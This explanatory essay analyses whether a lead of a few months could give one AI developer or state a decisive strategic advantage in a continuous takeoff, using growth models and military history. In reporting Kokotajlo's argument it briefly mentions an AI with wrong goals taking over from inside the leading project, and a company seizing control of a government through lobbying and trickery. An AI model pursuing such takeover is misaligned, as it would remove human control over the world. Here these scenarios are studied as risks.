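# Short final doubling times in a continuous AI takeoff: is a lead of a few months decisive?

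## What is a continuous takeoff, and why might its last doublings be short?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The takeoff is continuous if AI capability rises without sudden jumps, though it may still be quick. Many people who expect a continuous takeoff also expect progress to speed up, so that a doubling of capability or output that took years at the start takes months near the end. The companies and states competing to build the most capable systems are often only a few months apart, and the question is whether a lead of that size would then be enough for one of them to dominate all the others.

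In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the strongest kind of dominance a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. A government that could take over the world but chose not to would still have a decisive strategic advantage, because the term refers to what its holder could do. A company would need more than the best product and most of its industry's profit to have one.

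CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after that. Someone can expect transformative AI to arrive late and still expect the takeoff to last only a year.

### Continuity and speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020), he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Continuity depends on the shape of the capability curve. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines progress as discontinuous if either AI's capability or the rate at which it changes jumps. A takeoff that speeds up without such a jump is continuous, however short it is.

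The same essay illustrates the difference with guns and nuclear weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows in most respects, and the arquebus, the musket and the rifle each improved on what came before. Progress sped up enormously in the industrial revolution, but firepower still grew without a sudden jump until nuclear weapons, which were different because a chain reaction does not occur until every part of the design is in place. Most technologies are more like guns, in that they consist of many small innovations, and an inventor who lacks a few of them can normally build a somewhat worse version somewhat sooner.

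A continuous takeoff can still be fast. The review *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is hardly higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski. The review discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves without jumps, yet goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

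The best-known attempt to quantify this uses world economic output. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling will likewise come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%, so the definition amounts to a claim that the economy will pass through intermediate growth rates before reaching extreme ones. In the fast scenario he argued against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

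Christiano argued from the usual pattern of technology that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one, which will already have most of the effect. He thought the gap between AI that could raise growth to, say, 50% a year and AI that could raise it to 100% would likely be years, not months or decades.

"Slow" is a misleading word for a continuous takeoff. Christiano expected the process to take only a few years, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. He also expected AI to transform the world earlier than proponents of a fast takeoff did, because he thought the upheaval would start well before superintelligence, while they thought it would start when superintelligence arrived. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively suggests that a smooth takeoff will, on average, finish on an earlier date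 than an abrupt one, because if weaker AI systems already speed up research, stronger ones arrive sooner.

In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of a sudden takeoff, disputed the word "sooner". He observed that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects of AI later than he does, and place them earlier only in relation to superintelligence. I think the two sides are making different comparisons. If the difficulty of building AI is held fixed, the smooth path is quicker, but the people who believe in smooth paths tend to have later dates.

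Yudkowsky's deeper objection, which is harder to set aside, is that smooth progress in the technology need not produce smooth effects. He pointed out that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one but was of little use, and that a pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 0.999. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ended. If he is right, world output will never go through short final doublings. The discussion below assumes a continuous takeoff and examines its consequences.

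### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double. The quantity might be AI capability, AI software efficiency or economic output, and these may double at different rates.

In exponential growth the doubling time stays constant. If y is the quantity, its rate of increase is proportional to its size:

dy/dt = s·y

Here s is the growth rate, and the doubling time is about 0.69/s. An economy that grows steadily at 3.5% a year doubles every twenty years, whatever its size.

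In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with size. The equation, in the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

dy/dt = s·y¹⁺ᴮ, with B greater than zero.

The growth rate is now s·yᴮ, so a larger economy grows proportionally faster, and each doubling takes 2⁻ᴮ times as long as the one before. With B equal to 1, every doubling takes half as long as its predecessor. Suppose that the first takes eight years:

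| Length of doubling (years) | Years elapsed at its end | Size (start = 1) | Average growth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 19% |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 41% |
| 1 | 15 | 16 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 32 | 300% |

The first doubling takes more than half of the total time. The last two together take eighteen months and add 24 of the 31 units of growth. If the quantity had kept doubling every eight years, it would have grown less than fourfold over the same period. The curve has no sudden jumps, so this is a continuous takeoff by any definition.

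It is also a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, since the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins. Curves of this family pass his test if each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before it, so that a four-year doubling is followed by one of at least a year. A hyperbolic curve whose doublings shrank tenfold each time would be just as smooth but would fail the test, so a continuous takeoff is not necessarily slow. Even in a slow takeoff, the later doublings can become very short.

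The standard explanation for this acceleration is feedback through ideas. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to his technical paper, gives a worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology gets twice as much from the same inputs, which raises output to four. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each of the four grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Because they have all tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. Output therefore doubles twice in the first generation and slightly more than three times in the second. Technology drives the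 acceleration because an idea, unlike a factory, can be used everywhere at once. If technology is held fixed, growth stops accelerating.

If the table continued with doublings of three months, six weeks and so on, infinitely many would fit in before the end of year 16, which is absurd. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and derived a "doomsday" of infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had halved by 2020. Roodman's own fit to world output puts the explosion in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, but he doesn't believe output will become infinite, because innovations take time to spread and output needs energy and natural resources. When he added exhaustible resources to his simulation, output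 collapsed instead of exploding.

Physical limits must end the series, but how short the doublings get before then is an important open question. A series that stops at one-year doublings looks the same for most of its length as one that stops at one-month doublings.

### Precedents in world output

Past growth gives some support to the idea that doublings get shorter. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. It extends the list with future doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, but treats it as very uncertain whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

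Estimates of how strongly growth has depended on the size of the economy agree reasonably well. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a doubling of the world economy is associated with an absolute annual increase 2.8 to 3.4 times as large, compared with twice as large under exponential growth. That corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Roodman, using data back to 10,000 BCE, estimated 0.55, at which each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Historical doubling times therefore shrink more gradually than those in the table and are well within Christiano's limit of a quarter.

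AI Impacts also tested that limit against estimates of gross world product. It checked whether each doubling of output followed an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long, and found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. The other probable exception is the period between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when output doubled in six thousand years with no record of an earlier doubling within twenty-four thousand. The industrial revolution was not an exception. A takeoff faster than Christiano's "slow" one would therefore be unusual, but not unprecedented. I would not lean heavily on this, because the earliest figures are sparse and the older exception appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, the kind of transition that believers in a fast takeoff have in mind.

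Another reason for caution is that the historical acceleration stopped. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the 15-year doubling was followed by one of 20 years and then by a longer one. Roodman likewise found that growth since 1990 has been slower than his model would predict from earlier history. Part of the explanation may be demographic. For most of the past ten thousand years, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, after which richer societies had fewer children. If machines could replace human labour, this feedback could start again, because more output could buy more machines. But that is a conjecture, and the historical curve cannot confirm it.

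The shape of the curve is disputed. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* devotes much of its length to how well anyone can estimate growth rates in the distant past. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as three eras of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) rather than a single hyperbola, with each era growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. He suggests, weakly by his own account, that a new mode could appear within a century and double output in a matter of days. On his reading, doubling times stay constant for a long time and then drop to a new level, rather than shrinking steadily. Both his reading and the hyperbolic one allow doubling times far shorter than any in living memory.

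How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how quickly output doubles. If output doubles every twenty years, a six-month lead is a fortieth of a doubling and hardly noticeable, but if it doubles every six months, the same lead is a whole doubling. Christiano listed a decisive strategic advantage among the features of the fast scenario, which involves a jump. The question is whether a continuous takeoff, which has no jump, could also produce such an advantage because its last doublings had become as short as the leader's lead.

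## How much capability does a lead of a few months represent?

Suppose that two developers follow the same growth path, and that one of them is always L months behind the other. The follower will reach the leader's present level in L months, so L is the leader's clock-time lead. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's at the same moment. If y(t) is the leader's level at time t, the follower's level is y(t − L), and the ratio is

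R = y(t) / y(t − L)

A follower L months behind has the capability the leader had L months ago, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is the factor by which the leader has grown in the last L months. When growth speeds up, this ratio rises even though the lead is still L months. This is true for both companies and states.

### Constant doubling times

If the level doubles every T months, L months contain L/T doublings, so

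R = 2^(L/T)

| Doubling time (T) | Ratio for a 3-month lead | Ratio for a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.008 | 1.015 |
| 4 years | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 1 year | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so a three-month lead makes the leader less than 1% richer. With the four-year and one-year doubling times in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, the same lead amounts to 4% and 19%. The leader is three times as capable as the follower only if doublings take less than two months. Because L is in the exponent, doubling the lead squares the ratio, which makes little difference in the top rows and a very large difference in the bottom rows.

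If the doubling time stays constant, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's does too, but the absolute difference grows. Suppose capability doubles every year and the leader is at 100. A follower three months behind is at 84. A year later they are at 200 and 168, so the difference has grown from 16 to 32, but the leader is still 19% ahead.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligent AI will dominate everyone else. On this common view, once progress depends only on how good the best AI systems are at AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, and will grow faster and faster. With a fixed lag and steady exponential growth, the absolute difference in capability does grow this way, but the ratio stays constant. The ratio grows only if the leader gets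 further ahead in time or the doublings get shorter.

### Hyperbolic growth

On a hyperbolic curve the doublings do get shorter. In the simplest case, with B equal to 1, the level is

y = 1/(s·r)

where r is the time remaining until the point at which the curve would become infinite. Half the time remaining means twice the level. A follower who is L months behind on the same curve has r + L months remaining, so

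R = (r + L)/r = 1 + L/r

If the first doubling takes eight years, the leader reaches 16 times its starting level after fifteen years, with one year remaining. A follower three months behind has fifteen months remaining and is at 12.8 times the starting level, so the leader's level is 1.25 times the follower's.

For other values of B the ratio is (1 + L/r) raised to the power 1/B. Roodman's estimate from the history of world output, 0.55, gives a power of about 1.8. The table compares the two curves for a three-month lead:

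| Months remaining (r) | Ratio if B = 1 | Lead in doublings if B = 1 | Ratio if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.125 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The curve with the smaller B gives the larger ratios, even though its acceleration is milder, because the rows compare the curves at the same distance from the end, and at that distance it is growing faster. Its doublings shrink less from one to the next, so more of them have to fit into the time remaining.

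A follower who stays exactly three months behind the leader can be only slightly less capable for more than a decade, because most of the gap opens very late. On the curve with B equal to 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's takes fifteen years to rise from 1.02 to 1.25, then reaches 2 nine months later and 4 two months after that. The ratio passes 2 exactly when the time remaining equals the lead, so a one-year lead makes the leader twice as capable with a year to go, while a three-month lead does so only with three months to go.

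The constant-doubling formula exaggerates the gap when it uses the next doubling time. With six months remaining, the next doubling will take three months, so the formula gives a ratio of 2^(3/3) = 2 for a three-month lead. The true ratio is 1.5, because the lead reflects the leader's growth over the past three months, when progress was slower.

It is very uncertain how much time would remain once AI could improve itself. *Hyperbolic takeoff* estimates it with a growth model of this family. The essay uses rough figures for 2021, about $50 billion of AI software revenue and $100 billion of investment in AI, and assumes that revenue would rise to $60 billion the next year. From these it calculates that spending on AI improves AI at a rate about a hundred times faster than the one Roodman found for human civilisation. It then supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning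 AI that can substitute for human effort, arrives immediately and that all of world output goes into improving it. Under these assumptions, world output doubles in around 70 days and the curve becomes infinite after eight months.

The essay regards this scenario as biased towards a fast takeoff, because trying to spend all of world output on AI would drive up the price of chips and everything else involved. It puts the practical limit on spending at 10% to 20% of world output. After adding uncertainty about the inputs, it gives a median of three months from AGI to the end of the curve, with an interquartile range of one month to one year. If AGI arrives when the forecasting community expected, rather than when the essay's author did, the figures roughly triple, to a median of one year and a range of four months to three years.

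On the simplest curve, a three-month lead gives a capability ratio of 1.75 with four months remaining, 1.25 with a year remaining, and 1.08 with three years remaining. These estimates cannot settle which is closer to the truth, because they depend on a few market totals from 2021, and a reader objected that the essay had greatly overstated the cost of training large models. But they show how much the value of a lead depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

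### How long the gap stays open

Suppose that physical limits stop both sides at the same level, which the leader reaches with c months still remaining on the curve. At that moment the ratio is at its peak, 1 + L/c. The leader then stays where it is while the follower keeps climbing, and after a further m months the ratio is

R = 1 + (L − m)/c

After the leader reaches the ceiling, the ratio of its capability to the follower's falls in a straight line. The ratio reaches 1 when m, the number of months since the leader reached the ceiling, equals L, the lead in months. With a three-month lead and a ceiling one month before the end of the curve, the ratio is 4 when the leader reaches the ceiling, 3 a month later, 2 after two months, and 1 after three.

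In this example, the leader is at least twice as capable as the follower for four months, two before it reaches the ceiling and two after. It is at least three times as capable for only six weeks. A higher ceiling raises the peak ratio much more than it lengthens the leader's advantage. If growth continued until three days before the end of the curve, the peak ratio would be about 31, but the follower would still reach the ceiling three months after the leader. However high the ceiling, a three-month lead on this curve keeps the ratio above 2 for no more than six months and above 10 for no more than about three months and ten days, so a very large advantage lasts about as long as the lead itself.

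The arithmetic conflicts with the dominance doctrine, which holds that even a small lead at the start of automated research can become insurmountable. A follower on the same path with the same ceiling can close any lead by waiting. To keep its advantage, the leader has to change the follower's path or raise its own ceiling while it is ahead, for instance by taking control of resources that the follower needs.

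The follower may also progress more slowly than the leader did, which makes the window longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about verifying agreements between states to restrain AI development, treats a lead as time to respond, because a follower that secretly pushes ahead must first catch up. It measures the follower's lag in months of full-speed progress and treats the follower's research capacity, relative to the leader's, as a separate quantity. This distinction is also useful outside arms control. A state three months of full-speed progress behind a leader that has stopped would catch up in three months at full speed, but would need six if it could work only half as fast.

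### Leads in months and leads in doublings

A lead can be measured in months or in doublings of the economy, and an answer that sounds fast in one unit may sound slow in the other. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 post proposed splitting the dispute about slow and fast takeoff into separate questions, each answered in both units. One is how large a lead a team needs over the others to have a decisive strategic advantage. Another is how much time people have to solve the hard problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend).

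The comment gave two imaginary people as examples. Alice expects economic growth to accelerate and large, centralised AI projects to have an advantage, but thinks people will find it fairly easy to keep their systems under control. Her view of the lead is fast in both units. Her view of alignment is fast in wall-clock time, because everything happens quickly, but slow in doublings, because a lot of progress happens before the problem has to be solved. Bob expects little acceleration until, many decades from now, a first system crosses some threshold and spirals out of control. His view of the lead is also fast, but his view of alignment is slow in both units because the threshold is so far away.

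Alice and Bob both have fast views of the lead, but the two units can come apart there as well. If a team needs to be n doublings ahead and each doubling takes T months, the lead it needs in clock time is

L = n·T

One person might think that a team must be four times as capable as its rivals, or two doublings ahead, to dominate them. That would take a lead of 46 years at a doubling time of 23 years, but if this person expects doublings to shrink to six weeks, a lead of three months is enough. Someone else might think that an advantage of 7%, a tenth of a doubling, would be decisive, but expect doublings never to take less than ten years. A team would then need to be at least a year ahead. The first person requires a much larger advantage but has more reason to worry about a rival who is three months ahead.

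Whether to measure a lead in doublings or months depends on the purpose. Doublings measure how much progress separates the two sides, but months matter for anything that does not speed up along with AI, such as negotiating a treaty or building a power station. If a leader needs six months to turn better software into working factories, a three-month lead is too short, however many doublings it contains.

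### Assumptions behind the ratio

The formulas use a fixed lag, but the lag may change. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a hypothetical developer that uses each generation of its models to train the next. A fast follower could use the newest model to train a better one and take the lead without having paid for the earlier generations. The follower would need access to the leader's best model, which the leader could refuse by keeping it for internal use. If the lag shrinks as progress speeds up, the ratio will grow more slowly than in the tables and may even fall.

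The lag is also hard to define, because developers release models every few weeks or months while the formulas assume a smooth curve. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 describes three ways to measure it. One can compare the follower's model with the closest leading model above it, the closest one below it, or a smooth line fitted through all the leading models, which scaling01 prefers. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 100 in January and one scoring 120 in May, and the follower releases one scoring 110 in June. The follower is one month behind the better model and five months behind the worse one. A straight line between the leader's two models passes 110 in March, which makes the lag three months. The choice hardly affects the ratio at a doubling time of 23 years, but at a doubling time of three months, lags of one, three and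 five months give ratios of 1.3, 2 and 3.2.

The meaning of a lead also depends on what is doubling. If it is software efficiency, a ratio of 2 means the leader can do the same work with half the computing power, so a follower with twice as many chips would cancel the advantage. If it is economic output, the leader produces twice as much as the follower, including chips. An eightfold lead in software does not give a company eight times its rival's revenue, let alone make a country eight times as rich as its neighbour.

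The formulas also don't show how large a ratio would be decisive. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of a race seem to imagine that at some level of capability, AI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone whose AI is weaker, even if it is only one level below. If they are right, a ratio of 1.2 could be enough if only the leader had reached that level. The paper says AI development may instead be more continuous, so that no single step has this effect, and military strength may depend mainly on how many drones and other important weapons each side has. In that case, even a leader with four times the capability might not dominate a follower who had built more of these weapons.

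## Why think months could do what decades did in the industrial era?

The best-known attempt to say how long a decisive lead would have to be uses the history of war. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, was answering people who expect a continuous takeoff and conclude that no single project will dominate, because its rivals will always be only slightly weaker and can unite against it. They often cited Christiano, whom Kokotajlo had recently heard say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo granted this slogan and argued that a decisive strategic advantage could arise anyway:

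1. The future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.
2. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
3. A lead of 3 years (at 10 times the speed) or 0.3 years (at 100 times) would therefore be enough in the future.
4. Technology projects often have leads of about this length, and a leading AI project could keep one for several years.

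He concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world. The 30% is a judgement, not a calculation, and he said he was not very confident in the argument as a whole. He worried most that an AI with the wrong goals might take over from inside the leading project. He also thought that a project with a well-behaved AI might hold back from conquest and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

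For the fourth premise, he thought a one-year gap between the first and second projects was normal, and he expected the leading companies to stop sharing their discoveries early in the takeoff. He later found a mistake in his reasoning about how leads last, but he still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive.

### Converting months into decades

If a decisive advantage always takes the same number of doublings, the lead it requires shrinks in step with the doubling time. The table turns this around and gives the industrial-era equivalent of a lead during the takeoff:

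| Lead | Progress 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 15 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

A lead of a few months meets the 30-year standard only near the top of Christiano's range. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for six months to equal 30 years, and 120 times faster for three months to do so.

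In Kokotajlo's own scenario, the leader's advantage narrows from a year to six months, and he equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. Six months at 10 to 100 times the normal speed would equal only 5 to 50 years, so his figures imply progress 30 to 300 times faster than normal. He may have assumed that progress would have sped up further by then. In an August 2025 discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he gave the lower figure of 50 years for six months at 100 times the normal speed.

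The speed-up would also grow during the takeoff. World output took roughly 40 years to double in the early twentieth century, so growth ten times faster would double it in four years, and growth 40 times faster would double it in one. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff uses these two doubling times. By Kokotajlo's standard, a six-month lead would be far from decisive when output doubled every four years, but would become decisive once it doubled every eight months.

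The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the second premise. If output doubles every 40 years, 30 years of growth make an economy only 1.7 times as large. Output grew more slowly in the nineteenth century, so the figure was lower then. A country with 1.7 times the output of its rivals combined would be formidable, but it would not necessarily be able to conquer them all. Kokotajlo's case therefore depends on weapons having improved in ways that output does not measure.

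### Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910

To compare countries across time, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results. A club player might have a rating of 1,500 and the world champion 2,800. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of 400 points gives 10/11, which Kokotajlo treats as a chance of winning of about 90%. A difference of 800 gives 99%.

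He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that Poland was at least 400 above Luxembourg. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them a 15% chance of victory under the formula. His main example imagines the whole of Germany in 1939 travelling back to 1910, where he rated it about 400 points above the entire world. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state had been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier and could have taken it over.

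The ratings make the claim more precise but don't add evidence for it. Chess ratings are based on many games, but no country has ever fought the world as it was 30 years earlier.

One reader objected that Germany's army would have stopped working in 1910 because it relied on trade and transport that did not yet exist. Tsarist Russia, the reader argued, could not have supplied the goods that the Soviet Union sold to Germany until 1941. Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish conquering western Europe, and the industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality. In the reader's view, the tanks would have won every battle until they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the industry there, or else reorganised its own economy within a year or two. When the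 reader persisted, Kokotajlo called himself "just an armchair general" and conceded that the objection might be right.

Part of this problem comes from the time travel, since a country that got 30 years ahead without it would have built the refineries and steelworks along the way. But that country might still depend on imports, just as an AI developer that bought its chips would depend on other firms. Having the best technology would be little help to either if the people they threatened controlled the supplies they needed.

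The same reader brought up the American invasion of Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet war, which had ended in 1989, so the reader saw this as close to a real 30-year gap. The United States was also far richer, yet it suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was unsure what it implied for AI. It at least suggests that a 90% chance of winning battles is a poor measure of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires control of the world afterwards.

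### Ships, aircraft and colonies

Kokotajlo supported his second premise with examples from the sea, the air and the colonies. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, that newer ships replaced these about a decade later, and that HMS Dreadnought also made its predecessors obsolete. By "obsolete" he meant that one new ship could defeat a combined fleet of old ones. He cited no naval historian for this strong claim. If it is true, a ten-year lead was enough at sea, and the figure of 30 years is too cautious.

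But no navy kept such a lead. When Britain launched the Dreadnought in 1906, all the major powers tried to copy it, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Another of Kokotajlo's readers thought better designs had mattered little in the battleship era, because every country with the necessary industry switched to the new type and the race started again. Being ready to build the next ship may have mattered more than designing it first.

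Kokotajlo claimed that if planes from any year of the twentieth century fought planes built 30 years later, only ammunition would limit how many the newer ones shot down. This is plausible for a dogfight between propeller planes and jets. Aircraft have also gone through seven classes in about a century, from the first warplanes to fifth-generation jets, so a 30-year gap is roughly two classes. But a dogfight doesn't account for how many planes each side can build, and the limit on ammunition matters a great deal to a small force trying to conquer the world.

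*A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) provides a broader check. It records when states adopted 29 kinds of land and air weapon, leaving out ships, and how long each state took to follow the first adopter. France, for instance, introduced artillery with a recoil mechanism in 1898, and Germany followed six years later. The countries at the technological frontier, in western Europe plus Russia and the United States, lagged by five to ten years on average. No country was always first. Prussia, and later Germany, led for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States for most of the twentieth.

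Prussia's breech-loading rifle shows how quickly an advantage could disappear. It fired three to five times as fast as the muzzle-loaders of the day, and soldiers could reload it lying down. It helped Prussia defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, but by 1870 all but a few states had adopted breech-loaders. Hariri and Wingender also found that states adopted a weapon about three years sooner if a neighbour had taken it up within a decade of its invention, even after they controlled for lasting differences between countries. The states with most to fear from a weapon therefore tended to copy it sooner.

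This evidence doesn't refute Kokotajlo's premise, which is about what a power could have done with a 30-year lead. The great powers copied each other too quickly for any of them to get that far ahead, so the premise has no direct test. On his conversion, their usual lag of five to ten years becomes six to twelve months if progress is 10 times as fast, and 18 to 37 days if it is 100 times as fast. A six-month lead at the slower speed would be an ordinary gap between great powers, which never let one of them conquer the rest, but at the faster speed it would be far larger than any of those gaps.

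The colonial cases matter because the frontier states were 30 years or more ahead of much of the rest of the world. Kokotajlo noted that small, advanced nations had repeatedly beaten large empires. He added that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to weapons. In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman (2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. They expanded partly by deferring to strong states in Asia and Africa, and disease greatly helped them in the Americas. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that European expeditions overseas lacked the innovations that had changed warfare within Europe. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas with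 170 men, a few cannon and some basic muskets, and the New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* credits local allies and disease for such victories. Scholars such as Jared Diamond and Philip Hoffman give guns a central place in Europe's rise, a widespread view that Sharman disputes. An academic review of *Empires of the Weak* calls his account polemical at times.

Sharman's argument mostly concerns the period before industrialisation, so the conquests of the nineteenth century can still serve as examples of what better technology can do. Sarah Kinkel writes in her review of *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans could dictate terms at gunpoint only for a relatively brief period. Sharman's argument is compatible with Kokotajlo's second premise, but it means that Pizarro and his fellow conquistador Hernán Cortés are no longer clear examples of technology's power.

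Analysts also disagree about how much technology decides wars between comparable armies. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the military analyst Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* divided theories of victory into those that stress numbers, those that stress technology, and those that stress force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. Biddle favoured force employment. He tested it on a German breakthrough in 1918, a failed British attempt in 1944 and the Gulf War of 1991, and with statistics and computer simulations. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, his theory did better than its rivals in every test. A 2005 review of *Military Power* describes a more modest claim, that force employment plays as big a role as numbers and technology.

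Biddle's work supports Kokotajlo's example but weakens the inference from it. The Germans of 1939 would have brought tactics learned in the First World War, which the armies of 1910 lacked. Thirty years of progress included experience as well as equipment. A developer three months ahead in AI may have much better designs but not have had time to learn how to fight with them, unless its AI can learn this from simulations.

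A much shorter lead may have been decisive when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* claims that the United States could have won automatically by attacking in that time, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted, but chose not to. If so, a four-year lead was enough in the 1940s, equivalent to about five months at 10 times the speed. But nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in destructive power, so they are weak evidence about a takeoff without such jumps.

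### Can a company do what a state could?

Kokotajlo's historical examples are mostly about states, but his conclusion also covers companies. One reader suggested it would be fairer to ask whether a single company sent back 30 years could win a decisive advantage for itself or for the country where it landed. Such a company would have better products than anyone else, but it would have no army, and its host government could seize it.

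Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo had derived the 30-year figure from the largest countries, which already had a substantial share of the world's resources. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times, relative to everyone else, to match the rest of the world. Most of the explanation of how it became dominant would have to be about those doublings, and we can learn little about them from a great power's 30-year lead.

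Kokotajlo answered that income is a bad measure of how close someone is to taking over. Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population when he landed in Mexico, and he ruled it three years later. Pizarro then did much the same in Peru, which Kokotajlo considered good evidence that Cortés wasn't just lucky. But if allies and disease explain these conquests, they show that a small group can exploit a divided or stricken society, not that a technological lead of a certain length is enough. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo said he imagined a company using its technology to help it gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than fighting it. That route needs no army, but it also means we can't use the 30-year gaps between fleets and air forces to estimate how long a lead the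 company would need.

### Does everything speed up equally?

Kokotajlo's third premise scales the whole industrial era down by a single factor. It holds only if invention, factory construction, weapons production, training and the war itself all go 10 or 100 times faster. If some of them do not, a lead of 0.3 years is not equivalent to a lead of 30 years.

Hariri and Wingender give examples of how long it took even determined governments to re-equip their forces. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and needed about five years to produce the two million that equipped its army. Britain's Navy Board began ordering copper plating for the hulls of its largest warships in 1779, and the whole Royal Navy had it by 1786. To go 100 times faster, Russia would have had to make its rifles in 18 days and Britain to plate its ships in 26. If research became 100 times faster but factories only 10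 times faster, the rifles would take six months, so a leader 0.3 years ahead would lose its design lead before it had armed its soldiers.

The copper plating also shows that one technology can spread at very different speeds. In 1786 every ship in the Royal Navy had it, but only 3% of the merchant fleet registered by Lloyd's of London did, and thirty years later still only 18% did. The navy could decide for all its ships at once, while merchants decided one by one. An AI takeoff could be just as uneven, with software changing in weeks while mines, power stations and armies took years.

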